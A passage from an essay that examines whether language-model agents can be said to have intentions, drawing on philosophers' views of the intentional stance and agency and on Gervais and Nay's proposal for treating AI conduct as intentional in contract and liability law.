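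Courts often treat this sort of persistence as evidence of purpose. It is weaker evidence that the agent had made the goal its own, since a language model normally rereads the user's request at every step. The experiment also doesn't distinguish an intention to build a server from an intention that there be a server. To separate them, the researchers could have let another program finish the server halfway through. An agent that then stopped would have intended only that there be a server. A student whose coursework is to build a server herself would carry on, because somebody else's server wouldn't fulfil her intention.

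### When people ascribe intentions to machines

People readily ascribe mental states to things they don't believe have minds. In the 1940s, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometrical shapes, and viewers described what the shapes wanted. According to Gervais and Nay, people are especially inclined to see purpose in something that replies in ordinary language, keeps track of the conversation and adapts to them. But Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, cite a study by Anicker and Flaßhoff in which only some of the people who talked to a chatbot regarded it as an agent.

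If Ben says "The assistant intends to send the report", he may only be treating it as if it had an intention, in order to predict what it will do. Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. To predict a chess computer's next move, for example, we assume that it wants to win and will choose sensible moves. Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke have argued that people usually predict robots' behaviour in this way without considering whether the mental states are real.

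Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, doubts that one can ascribe a mental state without any commitment about whether it exists. When Ben says that the assistant has an intention, he might believe that it has one just as Ana does. He might instead think that something non-mental, such as a line in the assistant's stored text, makes his sentence true, or he might regard the sentence as true only within a story. Datteri distinguishes all three from merely supposing that the assistant has an intention because doing so is useful.

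Someone who adopts the intentional stance has a practical reason to ascribe first-person beliefs, whether or not they think those beliefs are real. Ben can suppose that all five copies want the agent with task 14 to send the report, but he can't predict which of them will send it unless he also supposes that copy 3 takes itself to be copy 3.

Some philosophers go further and count certain artificial systems as agents of a limited kind. In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby reject two objections to this. Davidson thought that nothing could act intentionally without a large, connected network of beliefs and desires, but infants and animals seem to act together with others without such a network. John Searle thought that intentional states were biological, and Strasser and Wilby reply that living things may be only one kind of thing that can act. They suggest treating an artificial system as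 a rational agent only within the area for which people designed it, and not as morally responsible. The limit to one area is harder to apply to the agents of 2026, since the same agent may book a flight, write a program and answer a letter.

Baker would still deny that language-model agents have first-person intentions, but for a different reason. Even her minimal agency requires consciousness, and her full agency requires a concept of oneself. The line "I am copy 3" leads copy 3 to the right action, but that alone doesn't give it either one. Baker later accepted first-person sentences as evidence, but these are hard to use as evidence about language models, which can learn to produce them from example dialogues. Li and colleagues' results wouldn't persuade her either, since she could accept that a model distinguishes its own messages and still deny that it thinks of itself at all. Her position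 is consistent, but no experiment could change her mind.

Timaite and Castelle reject the question of how much agency a model has. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is something people ascribe to one another and to other things in particular social settings, not a property of an individual. These ascriptions affect who has to answer for what happens, and they worry that companies will call their products agents to avoid blame. Their view is plausible as an account of responsibility, but whether copy 3 sends the report depends on what is in its text, not on whether anyone regards it as an agent.

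### Intent in law

Gervais and Nay also want to keep responsibility with people, but they would do so by letting courts treat some actions of AI systems as intentional. They argue that legal intent has never depended simply on what was in someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had agreed in writing to sell his farm later said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because of what his words and conduct reasonably conveyed. American statutes already recognise contracts made by "electronic agents", even if no person reviews the agreement. Courts also ascribe intent to corporations, whose capacity for first-person thought is disputed.

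The proposal separates three matters that are easy to run together:

- whether an AI system has legal status as a person, which Gervais and Nay reject
- whether a court should treat its conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, such as a contract
- how the law should manage the risks, for instance through regulation or insurance

Gervais and Nay would have courts consider how far the system chose its own means, whether it kept to a goal despite obstacles, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where the company used it. Courts would need less evidence of the other kinds if the system was sold to children or hospitals. Conduct might then count as intentional in a claim for damages but not in a criminal trial. Gervais and Nay don't propose to find machines guilty, since nobody can punish or shame a machine.

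Someone might object that this effectively makes the system a legal person. They reply that the people and companies behind the system remain responsible, and that it gains no right to own property or go to court. They also argue that Timaite and Castelle's worry applies to the opposite view, because if courts treat a machine's behaviour as legally meaningless, everyone who built or used it can blame its autonomy and nobody is held liable.

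Gervais and Nay's own main example suggests that courts can sometimes do without machine intent. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about the death of a young chatbot user, the court allowed claims against the companies to go ahead. By Gervais and Nay's account, the judge considered how the companies had designed the chatbot and what harm they could have foreseen, and no one had to show that the chatbot intended anything.

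The idea of machine intent may be more useful in contracts. Suppose a company's purchasing agent writes to a supplier, "I'll take 500 units at that price." On this approach the company has probably bought them, whether "I" refers to the weights, the conversation or a character. If the harness had duplicated the agent a minute earlier and both duplicates sent the message, a court would consider whether the supplier could reasonably rely on both orders, without having to decide whether one agent had ordered twice or two agents had ordered once each.
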